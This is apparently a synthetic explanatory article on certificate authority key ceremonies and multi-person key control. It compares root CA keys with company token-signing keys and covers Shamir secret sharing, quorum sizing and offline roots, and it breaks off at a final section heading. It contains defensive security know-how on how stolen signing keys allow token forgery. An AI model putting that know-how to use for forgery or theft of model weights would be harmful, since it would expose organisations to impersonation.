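# Certificate authority key ceremonies as a benchmark for holding a company's identity keys

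## Certificate authorities, identity providers and the keys at their roots

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates, which are short files that bind a public key to a name, usually the address of a website. Browsers accept a site as genuine because a CA has signed its certificate. An identity provider does a similar job inside a company. It checks who a user or program is and issues a signed token, a short statement of identity or access rights, which the company's applications accept in place of a password. Both systems depend on a handful of private keys, and whoever holds one of them can sign certificates or tokens for anyone.

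Public CAs keep their most important keys on machines with no network connection, inside tamper-resistant hardware, and use them only in key ceremonies, which are scripted, recorded procedures with several custodians and a witness in the room. Companies usually hold their sign-in keys under weaker rules, although a thief could do comparable damage with them. Whether a company should copy the CAs depends on how similar the two kinds of key are, and judging that requires knowing what each key signs and who relies on the result.

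### Digital signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. To sign a message, the signer first runs it through a hash function, which turns it into a short number *h* that changes completely if a single character of the message changes. In RSA, the oldest scheme still in wide use, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*. The signer computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n* and attaches *s* to the message. Anyone can compute *s*^*e* mod *n* and check whether it equals *h*. Real systems also pad *h* in a standard way before signing. Nobody has published a practical way to compute *d* from *n* and *e* when *n* is large enough.

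A successful check shows that somebody used the private key on exactly this message, but not who used it. If an intruder copies the key, the intruder's signatures also pass the check and are mathematically indistinguishable from the owner's.

### From root CA to browser

To get a certificate for its website, a shop generates a key pair on its server, sends the public key to a CA, and proves that it controls the address, for instance by putting a file chosen by the CA at an agreed place on the site. The CA then signs a certificate that states the address, the public key and an expiry date. It signs with the key of an issuing CA, whose own certificate the root CA signed earlier, so the root key is not used to sign everyday certificates.

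When a customer visits, the server sends the shop's certificate along with the issuing CA's. The browser checks that the shop's certificate matches the site's address and is within its valid dates. It then checks the issuing CA's signature on the shop's certificate and the root's signature on the issuing CA's certificate, and looks for the root's public key in a list that came with the browser or the operating system. The server also signs part of the opening exchange to show that it holds the private key that matches the certificate, so a copied certificate is useless without that key.

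Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), the common rulebook of CAs and browser makers, a certificate is publicly trusted because its root comes preinstalled in widely available software. The rules apply to the root CA and every CA beneath it, but they become mandatory only when software makers adopt and enforce them. They don't cover a company that runs its own CA purely for internal purposes, even if every laptop in the building accepts that CA's root.

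### From identity provider to application

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) describes the usual sign-in sequence. The paper is a December 2025 draft of guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the final version the following September (NIST, 2026).

When an engineer opens the company's code repository, for example, the repository's server redirects the engineer's browser to the identity provider. The identity provider looks up the policy for that application and asks for the required credentials, such as a password and a hardware key. If they are valid, it signs a token and returns it to the browser, which passes it to the repository's server. The server checks the signature, applies its own access rules and lets the engineer in. Programs follow much the same steps without a person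 involved, as when a service account obtains a token to download data from a cloud service.

The repository receives the contents of the token and never sees the password. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) defines federation as a person authenticating to a relying party that does not check the person's credentials directly. A relying party is a system that accepts a certificate or token because it trusts the signer. The guidelines use the older word "assertion" for a token that states identity. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires a token to carry at least the issuer, the user, the audience (the application it is meant for), the time of issue, a window of validity, a unique identifier, the time of the user's last real login, and a signature over the whole token.

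To check the signature, the application needs the identity provider's public key, which it gets from the published key set, a list at a web address that the identity provider controls. When the identity provider changes keys, it lists the new key beside the old one for a while so that sign-in keeps working, and it retires a key by deleting it from the list. Applications fetch the list over an ordinary encrypted web connection, so company sign-in depends on the public certificate system. Someone who obtained a false certificate for the identity provider's address and diverted traffic to their own server could give applications a false list of keys.

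In the design that Galluzzo and Regenscheid call stateless, the application relies on the information inside each token instead of checking with the identity provider. This works well at large scale and across company boundaries, but it makes revoking a token before it expires hard. It also means that if someone steals the key and forges a token, the application won't detect that the identity provider never issued it.

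### The two chains compared

| | Root CA key | Issuing CA key | Token-signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it signs | Certificates of issuing CAs | Certificates of websites | Tokens for users and programs |
| Who relies on it | Browsers and other software worldwide | The same | The applications of one company, or of many customers of one cloud service |
| How they learn the key | A list that ships with the software | A certificate with the root's signature | A published key set, fetched over the web |
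| Life of the key | Around twenty years | A few years | At most 30 days to 1 year, in Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft |
| Life of what it signs | A few years | At most 200 days | About an hour |
| Number of signatures | Perhaps a few hundred in all | Up to millions | Often hundreds of thousands a day |
| What a thief can forge | An issuing CA, and through it any website | Any website | Any user, at any application that accepts the key |

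A root certificate of the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt runs from 2015 to 2035, and the certificates of its issuing CAs last about three years. The CA/Browser Forum adopted a limit of 825 days for website certificates in 2017, and the limit has been 200 days since March 2026. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that token-signing keys last at most 30 days where a cloud provider uses common keys across its customers, three months where each customer has a separate key, and a year where an organisation runs its own identity provider on site. They recommend that tokens last no more than an hour.

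A root CA signs when it needs a new issuing CA and when it updates its list of revoked ones, so its key can stay offline in a safe for nearly its whole life. A token-signing key is used far more often. In a company of 5,000 people, if each person uses ten applications through an eight-hour day and needs a fresh token for each application every hour, the key makes 400,000 signatures a day, not counting tokens issued to programs. These counts are rough, but the gap is so wide that precision hardly matters. A token-signing key has to stay online, which is the main reason to doubt that CA practice carries over in full.

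A stolen root key usually endangers more organizations than a stolen token-signing key, but it is harder to exploit. The theft of a public root's key endangers every website visited by the people who rely on that root, whereas the theft of a token-signing key normally exposes one company, or at worst one cloud provider's customers. However, a false certificate for a bank is little use until the thief also gets between the bank and its customers. Most tokens work for whoever presents them, so a thief can send a forged one straight to the application from anywhere that can reach it. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

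"Any user, at any application" is the worst case. An application can require a registered device, or proof that the sender holds a second key that never leaves the engineer's laptop. It can also fetch each token directly from the identity provider, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid note gives it a chance to catch tokens the provider never made. They advise against granting access on a valid token alone. An application that does so will accept a forged token as if it were real. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo called attacks with a stolen signing key "much, much more challenging" to detect, since the tokens look legitimate.

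A CA cannot add its own root to browsers. Each browser maker decides which roots to accept through a root programme with its own rules, and it is independent of the CA and has its own reasons to refuse. In a company, the company's own administrators control the list of keys its applications accept, and they can often change it from a web page in a few minutes. A company therefore needs to guard that list as well as the private key.

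### What counts as an identity root

The term "identity root" is meant to cover both halves. An identity root is a key, or an account able to replace that key, whose holder can make an organisation's systems accept any identity. "Holder" here includes anyone who can make the key sign, whether or not they can copy it. A company's identity roots fall into four classes:

- Token-signing keys. A company that rents its identity provider from a cloud service does not hold these itself. In the division of labour that Galluzzo and Regenscheid give as an example, the cloud provider signs the tokens and runs the hardware that stores the keys, while the customer sets the access policies and the login rules.
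- The root key of an internal CA, which vouches for the company's own servers, laptops and programs, and sometimes for staff who log in with a certificate. An issuing CA under that root belongs here too, if nothing limits the names it may sign for.
- The keys or accounts that can change the published key set or the federation settings, which record whose tokens an application will accept.
- The credentials that administer the hardware security modules (HSMs), the tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them without releasing them. An HSM administrator may never see a key and still be able to let another program sign with it, or load a backup into another device.

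Intruders can reach signing certificates through the accounts in this list, which are easy to overlook because they don't look like cryptography. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the intruders in the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in December 2020, took over administrator accounts with privileged access to Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft's identity provider for a company's own servers. The intruders then exposed the signing certificates and created assertions that applications accepted as valid.

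Companies keep one or two emergency administrator accounts for when normal sign-in fails. These accounts are often exempt from the usual login rules, and the password is kept in an envelope. An emergency account holds no signing key, but its user can generate a key pair on a laptop, register the public key as a trusted signer, and then produce tokens in anyone's name whenever they like. The account is therefore an identity root, and the envelope deserves roughly the same care as the signing key.

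An account is an identity root if it can get a new key accepted without anybody else's agreement. By this standard, half the senior administrators in a large company may well be identity roots, and one might object that the term then picks out nothing special. Having that many roots would be uncomfortable for the company, but the company can change it. If it takes that power away from an account, or requires a second person to approve the change, the account alone is no longer a root.

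An ordinary user's session token does not meet the definition. It names one person and one audience, and it expires, ideally within the hour. A thief can use it to do what that person could do, which may be serious, but cannot turn it into a token for somebody else without the private key. A token from the session of an administrator who may change federation settings is a harder case. Until it expires, a thief can use it to install a key that will keep working afterwards. The root in this case is the administrator's account, and the token gives temporary access to it. Requiring a fresh login before any such change would be sensible.

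At a frontier lab, a company developing the most capable AI models, the most valuable thing to steal is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the lab. The lab can still lose its weights even if it encrypts them flawlessly in storage, because the storage system has to decrypt them for engineers and programs with permission, and it typically recognises permission by a token. An intruder with the token-signing key can forge a token in an authorised engineer's name and use it to obtain the decrypted weights, while the log records normal access by that engineer. Device checks, or limits on how much data can leave the building, might still stop the theft. Requiring a second engineer to approve the download may not help if the approval also goes through the company's sign-in system, because the intruder can forge that engineer's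 token just as easily.

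## The key ceremony and multi-person control

CAs avoid forged approvals by requiring the people who approve the use of a root key to be there in person. Several custodians enter a locked room, each with a smart card that the HSM requires before it will sign, and a witness watches them. The custodians don't authenticate through an identity provider, so an intruder can't use a forged token to approve the use of the key.

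The day a CA creates a root key matters more than any later day. A thief who copies the key that day can use the copy for as long as browsers trust the root, perhaps twenty years, however well the CA guards the original afterwards. The industry's rules on ceremonies therefore deal mostly with creating keys.

### What the rules require

Section 6.1.1.1 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* requires a CA that creates a root key to write a key generation script and follow it. The CA must also either film the whole process or have a qualified auditor watch it. In both cases, a qualified auditor must then issue a report with an opinion on whether the CA followed its ceremony and on the controls used to keep the key pair secret and intact.

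A careful CA would have an auditor attend the key ceremony and would also film it. The auditor can ask to see a serial number again, while the film shows only what the camera was pointed at. But investigators can replay the film years later, when the auditor has forgotten the details.

The same duties apply to the key of an issuing CA if an outside company will run it. If the root's own operator or an affiliate will run it, the script and the witness (or film) become a "should", which in technical standards means that a CA may depart from the practice for a good reason, and no auditor's report is required. This relaxation is strange, since an issuing CA's key can be used to certify any website, just as the root key can. Perhaps the Forum reasoned that the root can revoke an issuing CA, and that an operator whose root key has already passed an audit needs less oversight. Whatever the reason,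 the looser rules weaken the benchmark for companies, because a token-signing key is online all day and so is more like an issuing CA's key than the root key, which has the strictest ceremony rules.

A CA must generate every CA key in a physically secured place, inside a cryptographic module. The people who do this must hold trusted roles and work under "multiple person control and split knowledge", and the CA must log what they do. Afterwards, only people in trusted roles may back up, store or recover the key, and at least two of them must act together. The CA must keep the log for two years after it destroys the key or the last certificate for that key ends, whichever comes later. A root certificate may last about 25 years, so the CA may still be keeping the log after the people who took part in the ceremony have retired.

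The audits themselves follow WebTrust, the accountants' audit scheme for CAs. CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) lists eight things that a key generation script must contain:

- the roles and responsibilities of the participants
- approval for holding the ceremony
- the cryptographic hardware and activation materials it needs
- the specific steps
- the physical security of the location
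- procedures for storing the hardware and activation materials afterwards
- sign-off by participants and witnesses on whether they followed the script
- a note of any deviations

WebTrust also offers "illustrative controls", examples of how a CA might meet the criteria. The example for scripts lists equipment serial numbers and includes steps as detailed as checking the operating system and shutting down the machine. The script's note of deviations matters more than it may seem, because card readers fail and people mistype commands. Without a place to record these problems, staff would be tempted to pretend that nothing had happened.

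### A root ceremony from approval to signed log

On 27 and 28 August 2025, Starfield Technologies, a subsidiary of the domain registrar GoDaddy, created three root keys at its site in Phoenix, Arizona. Two were for website certificates and one for certificates that let companies display their logos beside their emails. GoDaddy's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report* (2025) lists the titles of a main script and eleven procedures for jobs such as initialising an HSM, generating a root and moving files by USB stick.

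The report does not describe the two days minute by minute. For that kind of detail the best public records come from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, whose operators sign its records with keys that they handle in very similar ceremonies. IANA, the body that manages the top of the directory, publishes nearly everything. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) collects the script, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system and the signing logs from a ceremony on 30 April 2026. ("KSK" stands for key-signing key.)

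A ceremony begins with management approving the script. This stops an insider from holding an unofficial ceremony or adding a step on the day, such as an extra backup. A witness holding the approved text can notice a command that isn't in it. The newest of Starfield's eleven procedures dated from 5 August, three weeks before the ceremony, and the accounting firm Schellman both reviewed the scripts and watched their execution. The review matters because whoever writes the script could hide a harmful command in it, and witnesses who tick off each line would then help carry out the attack.

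IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) assigns separate roles to the ceremony administrator, the safe security controllers, the crypto officers, the holders of recovery shares, and the internal and external witnesses. This separation stops one insider from doing everything alone. An administrator who could also open the safe, for example, might run a ceremony in secret. Under the DNS root's arrangements as Schlyter described them in *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010), a system administrator could enter the outer three tiers of the facility alone but needed an internal witness as escort to enter the fourth.

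Multi-person control also depends on confirming that the participants are the right people. At key ceremonies held by Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs internet infrastructure, a witness checks each participant's government photo ID at the door and records the document's type and number and the time of entry. This keeps out impostors and gives investigators a list of who attended. A staff member tests the audio and video recording before these checks begin.

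The equipment also needs checking, since an attacker could have swapped it in transit or in storage. In WebTrust's example controls, new HSMs arrive by registered mail in tamper-evident packaging, and staff inspect the seal and test the device before using it. Software is verified with a checksum. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), the laptop takes about nine minutes to hash its boot disc. The administrator reads the 64 digits of the hash aloud, four at a time, and the external witness writes them down. The other participants can compare them with the value from the organisation's first ceremony, which the script reproduces in an appendix.

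This check can fail because a laptop started from a doctored disc can display any checksum the attacker wants, including the correct one. Somebody therefore has to check the disc on a different computer that did not start from it. IANA also publishes its operating system, which lets outsiders inspect the software in advance and helps address a separate risk, that the official version is itself malicious.

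From here on, somebody reads each step aloud before performing it. Under the Packet Clearing House ground rules, the administrator also announces when a step is complete, and the witness notes the time and initials the page. Reading first slows the procedure, but it gives the witness a chance to object before the command is run.

Staff then initialise the HSM, which erases its contents and replaces its factory credentials. This removes any key or administrator account left by someone who had the device earlier. Starfield had separate procedures for the first initialisation, the final initialisation, and the initialisation of a partition, an isolated part of the HSM with its own keys and credentials.

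Once the HSM is clean, the custodians receive their cards. The HSM writes a credential to each card, and each custodian picks a PIN out of sight of the others and the cameras. One dishonest custodian, or a burglar with one card, then can't use the key. This protection works only if the custodians take their cards away afterward. If someone leaves the cards in the reader, as staff at the Dutch CA DigiNotar probably did before its collapse in 2011, a remote intruder can use the key without the custodians.

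The HSM then generates the root key pair. It draws random numbers, computes the two keys and releases only the public one, so nobody in the room, including the administrator, can copy the private key. The witnesses cannot see whether the numbers were random. A rigged HSM could produce a key that its maker can predict, and the ceremony would look the same. A CA relies on FIPS 140-3 validated hardware to protect against this. The CA/Browser Forum also has CAs check the public half of an RSA key for known faults. For example, the exponent must be an odd number of at least 3, and the modulus should have no factor below 752. These checks catch a broken generator, but a key rigged by a competent saboteur would pass them.

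The HSM then uses the new key to sign the root certificate, which states the root's own name and public key. Before the administrator enters the command, the participants compare the fields on the screen with the script. This check guards against signing the wrong thing, especially a certificate for an issuing CA that an insider secretly controls. Such a certificate would be almost as useful to the insider as the root key, and the insider wouldn't have to steal anything. Starfield's scripts then covered creating the issuing CAs' keys, signing their certificates and generating lists of revoked certificates. Doing this in the same session avoids having to open the safe again.

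The administrator reads out the finished certificate's hash, or fingerprint, and everyone checks it against their own copy. The certificate leaves the room on a USB stick, and if someone swapped the file on the way, browser makers might install an attacker's root instead of the CA's. GoDaddy's report prints the fingerprints of all three roots, so a browser maker can compute the fingerprint of the file it receives and compare. The fingerprint of GoDaddy TLS Root CA - R1 starts with 25CF3DA8, but the browser maker should compare all 64 digits. An attacker can find a certificate that matches the first eight in about 4 billion attempts, which an ordinary laptop can make within a day, while matching all 64 would take around 2^256 attempts.

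The CA then backs up the key to protect against fire, hardware failure and sabotage. Starfield copied its partition to a backup HSM. WebTrust's examples also include encrypted fragments that different people hold. The Forum's rules require a CA to keep critical cryptographic materials at an alternate location. A backup also gives a thief a second target, since anyone who could restore it alone would have a working root key. WebTrust's example controls therefore give backups at least as much protection as keys in use, and they require several people for recovery too.

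Staff shut the system down, seal the HSM, the cards and the disc in numbered tamper-evident bags, and put the bags in safes. The bags make secret access detectable, provided that someone compares the numbers at the next ceremony, but they do not prevent access. WebTrust's examples call for at least two trusted employees whenever anyone installs, repairs or disposes of the hardware between ceremonies.

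Participants sign at the end of the ceremony. Packet Clearing House tells them not to sign the attendance sheet any earlier, so that nobody attests to something that hasn't happened yet. Signatures make it hard for a participant to deny later what took place, or for the CA to quietly rewrite the record. Starfield's chief information security officer signed management's account on 18 September 2025. On the same day Schellman, which had physically observed every procedure, gave its opinion that the account was fairly stated "in all material respects". How useful that opinion is depends on who reads it and what they can do about a bad one.

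### Dual control, split knowledge and M-of-N control

Starfield used "multiple person control and split knowledge", according to GoDaddy's report, which does not give the number of custodians. Multiple person control, split knowledge and "M-of-N" are different protections, and a company can have one without the others, although people often use the terms interchangeably.

Dual control means two people must act. Split knowledge means no one person holds the whole secret. M-of-N control means any M of N named custodians must act together before anyone can use the key.

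Suppose a 16-digit code unlocks an HSM, and a guard lets people into the room only in pairs. If Anna and Ben both know the whole code, they are under dual control but there is no split knowledge, so either of them can use the key alone on a day the guard is ill. Suppose instead that Anna knows the first eight digits and Ben the last eight. Anna types hers on Monday, Ben types his on Tuesday, and the HSM stays unlocked for the rest of the week. Knowledge is split, but from Tuesday onwards anyone at the keyboard can sign without Anna or Ben.

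A quorum on a busy online key works roughly like this second arrangement. For an offline root, the custodians can meet for every use, and staff switch the HSM off afterwards. Custodians cannot meet 400,000 times a day to approve tokens, so a quorum for a token-signing key can control starting the HSM, changing its settings and restoring its backup, but the HSM has to sign each token without one.

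The common rules specify surprisingly little about the size of the quorum. The Baseline Requirements contain a heading for "n out of m" control with nothing under it, and they require at least two people for backup, storage and recovery. CPA Canada suggests a minimum "greater than 2 for Root CAs", but only as an example within an illustrative control. A CA whose root needs two custodians out of three could satisfy the Baseline Requirements.

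An HSM can enforce M-of-N control by counting cards. It holds the whole key but does not use it until operators present M cards. The quorum is then a rule in the HSM's software, and someone who can alter the software can skip it. Alternatively, each card can hold a share of the secret that unlocks the key, so that the secret can't be computed from fewer than M cards. These shares are usually made with Shamir's secret sharing.

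### Shamir's secret sharing

Cutting a code in half, as Anna and Ben did, is a poor way to share it. Each of them has only 100 million possibilities left to try, instead of 10 quadrillion, and if either forgets their half, the code is lost. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that has neither defect. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point.

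Let the secret be 11, and suppose that any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The HSM picks a random slope, say 5, and forms the line

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x* mod 17

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is the value of the line at *x* = 0. The custodians receive the values at 1, 2 and 3:

- *f*(1) = 16
- *f*(2) = 21 mod 17 = 4
- *f*(3) = 26 mod 17 = 9

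Custodians 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 mod 17. Stepping back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Custodians 2 and 3 get a slope of 9 − 4 = 5, and two steps back from 4 give 4 − 10 = −6, which is also 11 mod 17. For custodians 1 and 3, the difference is 9 − 16 = −7, or 10 mod 17, over two steps, so the slope is again 5 and the secret is 11.

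A single custodian learns nothing about the secret. Custodian 1 knows that the line passes through 16 at *x* = 1. If the secret is 11, the slope is 5; if the secret is 3, the slope is 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and since the HSM chose the slope at random, all 17 remain equally likely, however much computing power the custodian has. The scheme needs remainders because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, custodian 1 could tell that the secret was below 16.

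For a larger quorum, the HSM uses a curve instead of a line. It takes *M* points to determine a polynomial of degree *M* − 1, and any *M* − 1 points leave every secret equally possible. A 3-of-7 scheme therefore uses a parabola and hands out seven points on it. If the custodians who meet hold the points (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), the secret is the sum of the terms *y*ᵢ × ∏ *x*ⱼ / (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), where the product runs over all the other custodians *j* at the meeting. Real systems replace 17 with a far larger number to make guessing the secret infeasible.

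Combining the shares in Shamir's scheme puts the whole secret in one place, so the custodians should put their cards into an HSM and never type the shares into an ordinary computer. The basic scheme also can't detect a false share. If custodian 3 hands in 10 instead of 9, the calculation still runs but gives a wrong secret, and two custodians alone can't tell which of them is at fault.

### Choosing the size of the quorum

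A quorum has to be hard to corrupt and also hard to lose, and these aims pull against each other. Take seven custodians, any three of whom can use the key. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, which here covers bribery, blackmail and the theft of a card with its PIN, and that the seven chances are independent. The probability that exactly *k* are corrupt is

C(7, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(7 − *k*)

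where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from seven. There are 35 ways to pick three, so for *k* = 3 the result is 35 × 0.000125 × 0.8145, or about 0.36%. Adding the cases of four to seven corrupt custodians brings the total to about 0.38%. A sole holder would be corrupt 5% of the time, so the quorum cuts the risk by a factor of 13.

Now suppose instead that each custodian loses the card with probability 5%. The key becomes unusable only if five or more cards disappear, leaving fewer than three. The same formula gives about 6 chances in a million. Other arrangements come out as follows:

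| Custodians needed | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance that the key becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Two custodians who must both be present are much harder to corrupt than one, but the key is nearly twice as likely to be lost. When any three custodians can use the key, increasing the total from five to seven (3-of-5 to 3-of-7) makes corruption about three times more likely, because there are 35 possible trios instead of ten, but makes loss about 200 times less likely.

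That trade-off is probably a good one for a public root. A CA that loses its root key has to persuade every browser maker to accept a new one, which takes years, while three corrupt keyholders would still have to get past the guards and the safe to reach the HSM. A company can replace its own token-signing key far more quickly because it controls which keys its applications accept. Losing a key would therefore do it less harm, and it could reasonably prefer 3-of-5.

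The 5% figure is invented, and the benefit depends heavily on it. If each custodian has a 1% chance of being corrupt, a 3-of-7 quorum is almost 300 times less likely to fail than a sole holder. At 20%, the quorum fails about 15% of the time, which is only slightly better than a sole holder. Somewhere past 25% it becomes worse, because an attacker with a reasonable chance of corrupting any one custodian benefits from having seven to choose from. A company that worries about a capable state's intelligence service should not assume that its custodians are at the low end of that range.

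Even if a root stays in a safe for decades, the CA needs to check the cards regularly, because losses add up. If the 5% chance of losing a card applies to each year and the CA never replaces a lost card, each card has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty years, and the chance that fewer than three of the seven remain is 51%. If the CA counts the cards every year and issues a fresh set when one is missing, that risk stays near 0.01% over the twenty years.

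### Shared managers, offices and laptops

All these figures hold only if the custodians fail independently, and in a real company they mostly don't. If three of the seven report to the same manager and will do what the manager says, and the manager also has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.38% to about 5.4%. Splitting control among seven people then protects the company no better than a sole holder would.

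Keeping too many cards in one office also raises the risk of both theft and loss. If five of the seven cards are in one building, and the building has a 1% chance of burning down, the key has at least a 1% chance of becoming unusable, over a thousand times the figure in the table. If three are in one building, a single burglary can collect a quorum, though the burglar still needs the PINs. A 3-of-7 scheme should therefore have no more than two cards in any one place, which requires at least four places. Likewise, no manager should have more than two custodians reporting to them.

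A company cannot strictly meet the rule for managers with employees alone, because they all ultimately report to the chief executive. The operators of the DNS root solved this by using outsiders. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven crypto officers to activate the HSM, and the officers must come from organisationally separate parties with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which run the root between them. No executive at any of the three can order a quorum to appear. However, the outsiders have to travel to a ceremony, which is tolerable for planned events a few times a year but much less so during an outage at night.

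Laptops are the hardest case because they can undermine multi-person control even when the custodians are honest and independent. A company might let its seven custodians approve requests from their desks to avoid the inconvenience of ceremonies. If the company manages all seven laptops from one server, an administrator of that server can install software on every laptop, read the PINs as the custodians type them and approve any request.

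Custodians who meet in one room still have this problem, because they all look at the same screen. A compromised ceremony laptop can display a certificate for the CA's own issuing CA while sending the HSM one for the attacker's. The custodians then approve it in good faith, using genuine cards. If there is a 1% chance of this, the overall risk for 3-of-7 rises from 0.38% to about 1.4%, and adding more custodians doesn't reduce that 1%. A check that doesn't go through the laptop does help, such as an HSM with its own display, or a witness who reads the signed file on a separate computer before it leaves the room.

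## Offline roots, and what an always-on sign-in service can copy

A ceremony laptop stays switched off in a safe for the months between ceremonies, so an intruder has few chances to tamper with it. Keeping root keys offline probably protects CAs against remote attack more than anything else they do. A company can't keep its token-signing key offline, because its sign-in service has to sign tokens all day, but it can use an offline key to sign the online one. The benefit depends on how many applications check the offline key's signature, and most don't.

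### What counts as offline

A key is offline if the equipment that holds it has no network connection and staff switch it on only for planned use. Without a connection, a remote intruder cannot reach the equipment. Staff keep it switched off between uses because malicious software from a USB stick, or an insider alone in the room, could otherwise use the key unobserved. The definition covers every copy of the key, so if a backup is on a file server, the key is online even if the company keeps another copy in a safe.

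People also use "offline" for weaker arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it means | What an intruder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| On a separate network | The signing machine has its own cables and switches | Reach it from any other machine on that network, or through an administrator's remote link |
| Powered but idle | The machine runs all year but signs a few times | Make it sign at three in the morning |
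| In an HSM | Nobody can copy the key out of the device | Ask the HSM to sign, from a server with permission to use it |
| Offline | No connection, and no power between planned uses | Tamper with something that staff carry in, or break into the room |

An internal root CA on a virtual machine can still be exposed after a company removes that machine's network connection. The consultancy PKI Solutions warns in *Offline Certificate Authority* that the physical host is still on the network, so anyone who can log in to the host remotely can get at the CA.

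Cutting a machine off from the public internet isn't enough. In a 2017 discussion on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, a participant who signed as Tim objected that a rule requiring only this would permit cables to other systems with poor access controls. Tim suggested drawing a security perimeter and allowing no connection across it.

An offline machine still has to take in files to sign and give back the results. Most analysts think Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached the centrifuges' isolated control network on USB sticks. Keeping a machine offline therefore makes an attack slower and harder, and forces the attacker to go through people and objects that witnesses can inspect.

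### Two tiers of keys

A root that is switched off can't issue certificates to websites on demand, so every CA leaves everyday signing to its issuing CAs, as Let's Encrypt (2020) explained when it introduced a new root. The CA/Browser Forum requires this division. A root key may sign its own certificate, certificates for other CAs, and a few certificates for the CA's internal equipment and for checking revocation, but never a certificate for a customer's website.

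Under this arrangement, the root rarely has to sign anything. Let's Encrypt created two roots and six issuing CAs in one ceremony in September 2025 (Gable, 2025, *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*). In a year with no other signing to do, a root only has to sign an updated list of the CA certificates it has revoked, which the Forum requires at least every twelve months.

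The second tier is most valuable after a theft. If a thief copies an issuing CA's key, the CA must revoke that issuing CA's certificate within seven days of getting the evidence, and publish an updated revocation list within 24 hours of recording the revocation. The custodians open the safe and use the root key to sign the new list. The CA then switches to another issuing CA, or uses the root key to sign a certificate for a new one, and the affected websites get replacement certificates. Browser makers don't have to change their lists of roots, as they would if the thief had copied the root key.

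Revocation protects people only once it reaches their browsers. Many browsers never fetch the root's revocation list. Chrome and Firefox rely mainly on lists that their makers compile and send out, so the thief can keep using the key until those lists arrive. The seven-day limit also means that a CA must be able to gather its custodians within a week, so it should consider how far apart they live when choosing them.

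Let's Encrypt used the same machinery in May 2026 to repair a mistake. It had used its older roots to sign certificates for its newer ones, so that software that trusted only the old roots would accept the new ones. According to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), these certificates lacked a field that had been compulsory since June 2025. Let's Encrypt briefly stopped issuing certificates, changed the configuration, and then revoked and reissued the faulty certificates. It left its customers' certificates in place because they complied with the rules.

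No root had to be replaced, but the fault went unnoticed for about eight months. A ceremony witness who checks a certificate against the script can't catch a missing field if the script also omits it. When a key signs so rarely, people also have fewer chances to notice mistakes.

### The rules no longer say "offline"

The CA/Browser Forum no longer requires a root to be offline. Version 1.7 of its *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* required CAs to keep root systems "in an offline state or air-gapped from all other networks", but version 2.0 (2024) removed that requirement.

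The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot NS-008v3* (2025) later restored part of it by requiring root systems to be on physically separate networks from all other CA infrastructure. Apple, Google, Mozilla and all fifteen CAs that voted were in favour. CAs could choose between the old rules and the new until 12 November 2025, when the new ones became compulsory.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) define "air-gapped" as "physically and logically separated, disconnected, and isolated from all other Systems", but then use the term only in a note that root systems may be "Air-Gapped and otherwise". At least two people must authenticate before anyone gets physical access to a root system. Network access has no such two-person rule, only the general requirements for remote administrators: a device that the CA controls, a temporary encrypted connection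 and multi-factor login. The Baseline Requirements also require an authorised person to deliberately give a direct command for each certificate the root signs.

Read literally, these rules seem to allow a root that runs all year on its own network and signs when one administrator logs in and issues a command. A CA would have trouble justifying this setup to the root programmes, but a company copying the benchmark should know that the written rules require less than their reputation suggests.

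The Forum has had a good reason to treat offline systems separately, because its rules mostly concern machines on a network and some of them make an offline machine less safe. For example, the proposal for the CA/Browser Forum's *Offline CA Security Requirements* notes that a quarterly vulnerability scan would require staff to attach a scanning device to the root system. A motion before the CA/Browser Forum (2021) would have required air-gapped roots and given them their own section of rules, but it does not appear in the list of adopted versions. The current rules on vulnerability management cover the systems that issue certificates and those that support them, but do not mention root systems.

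### How Let's Encrypt's operator does it

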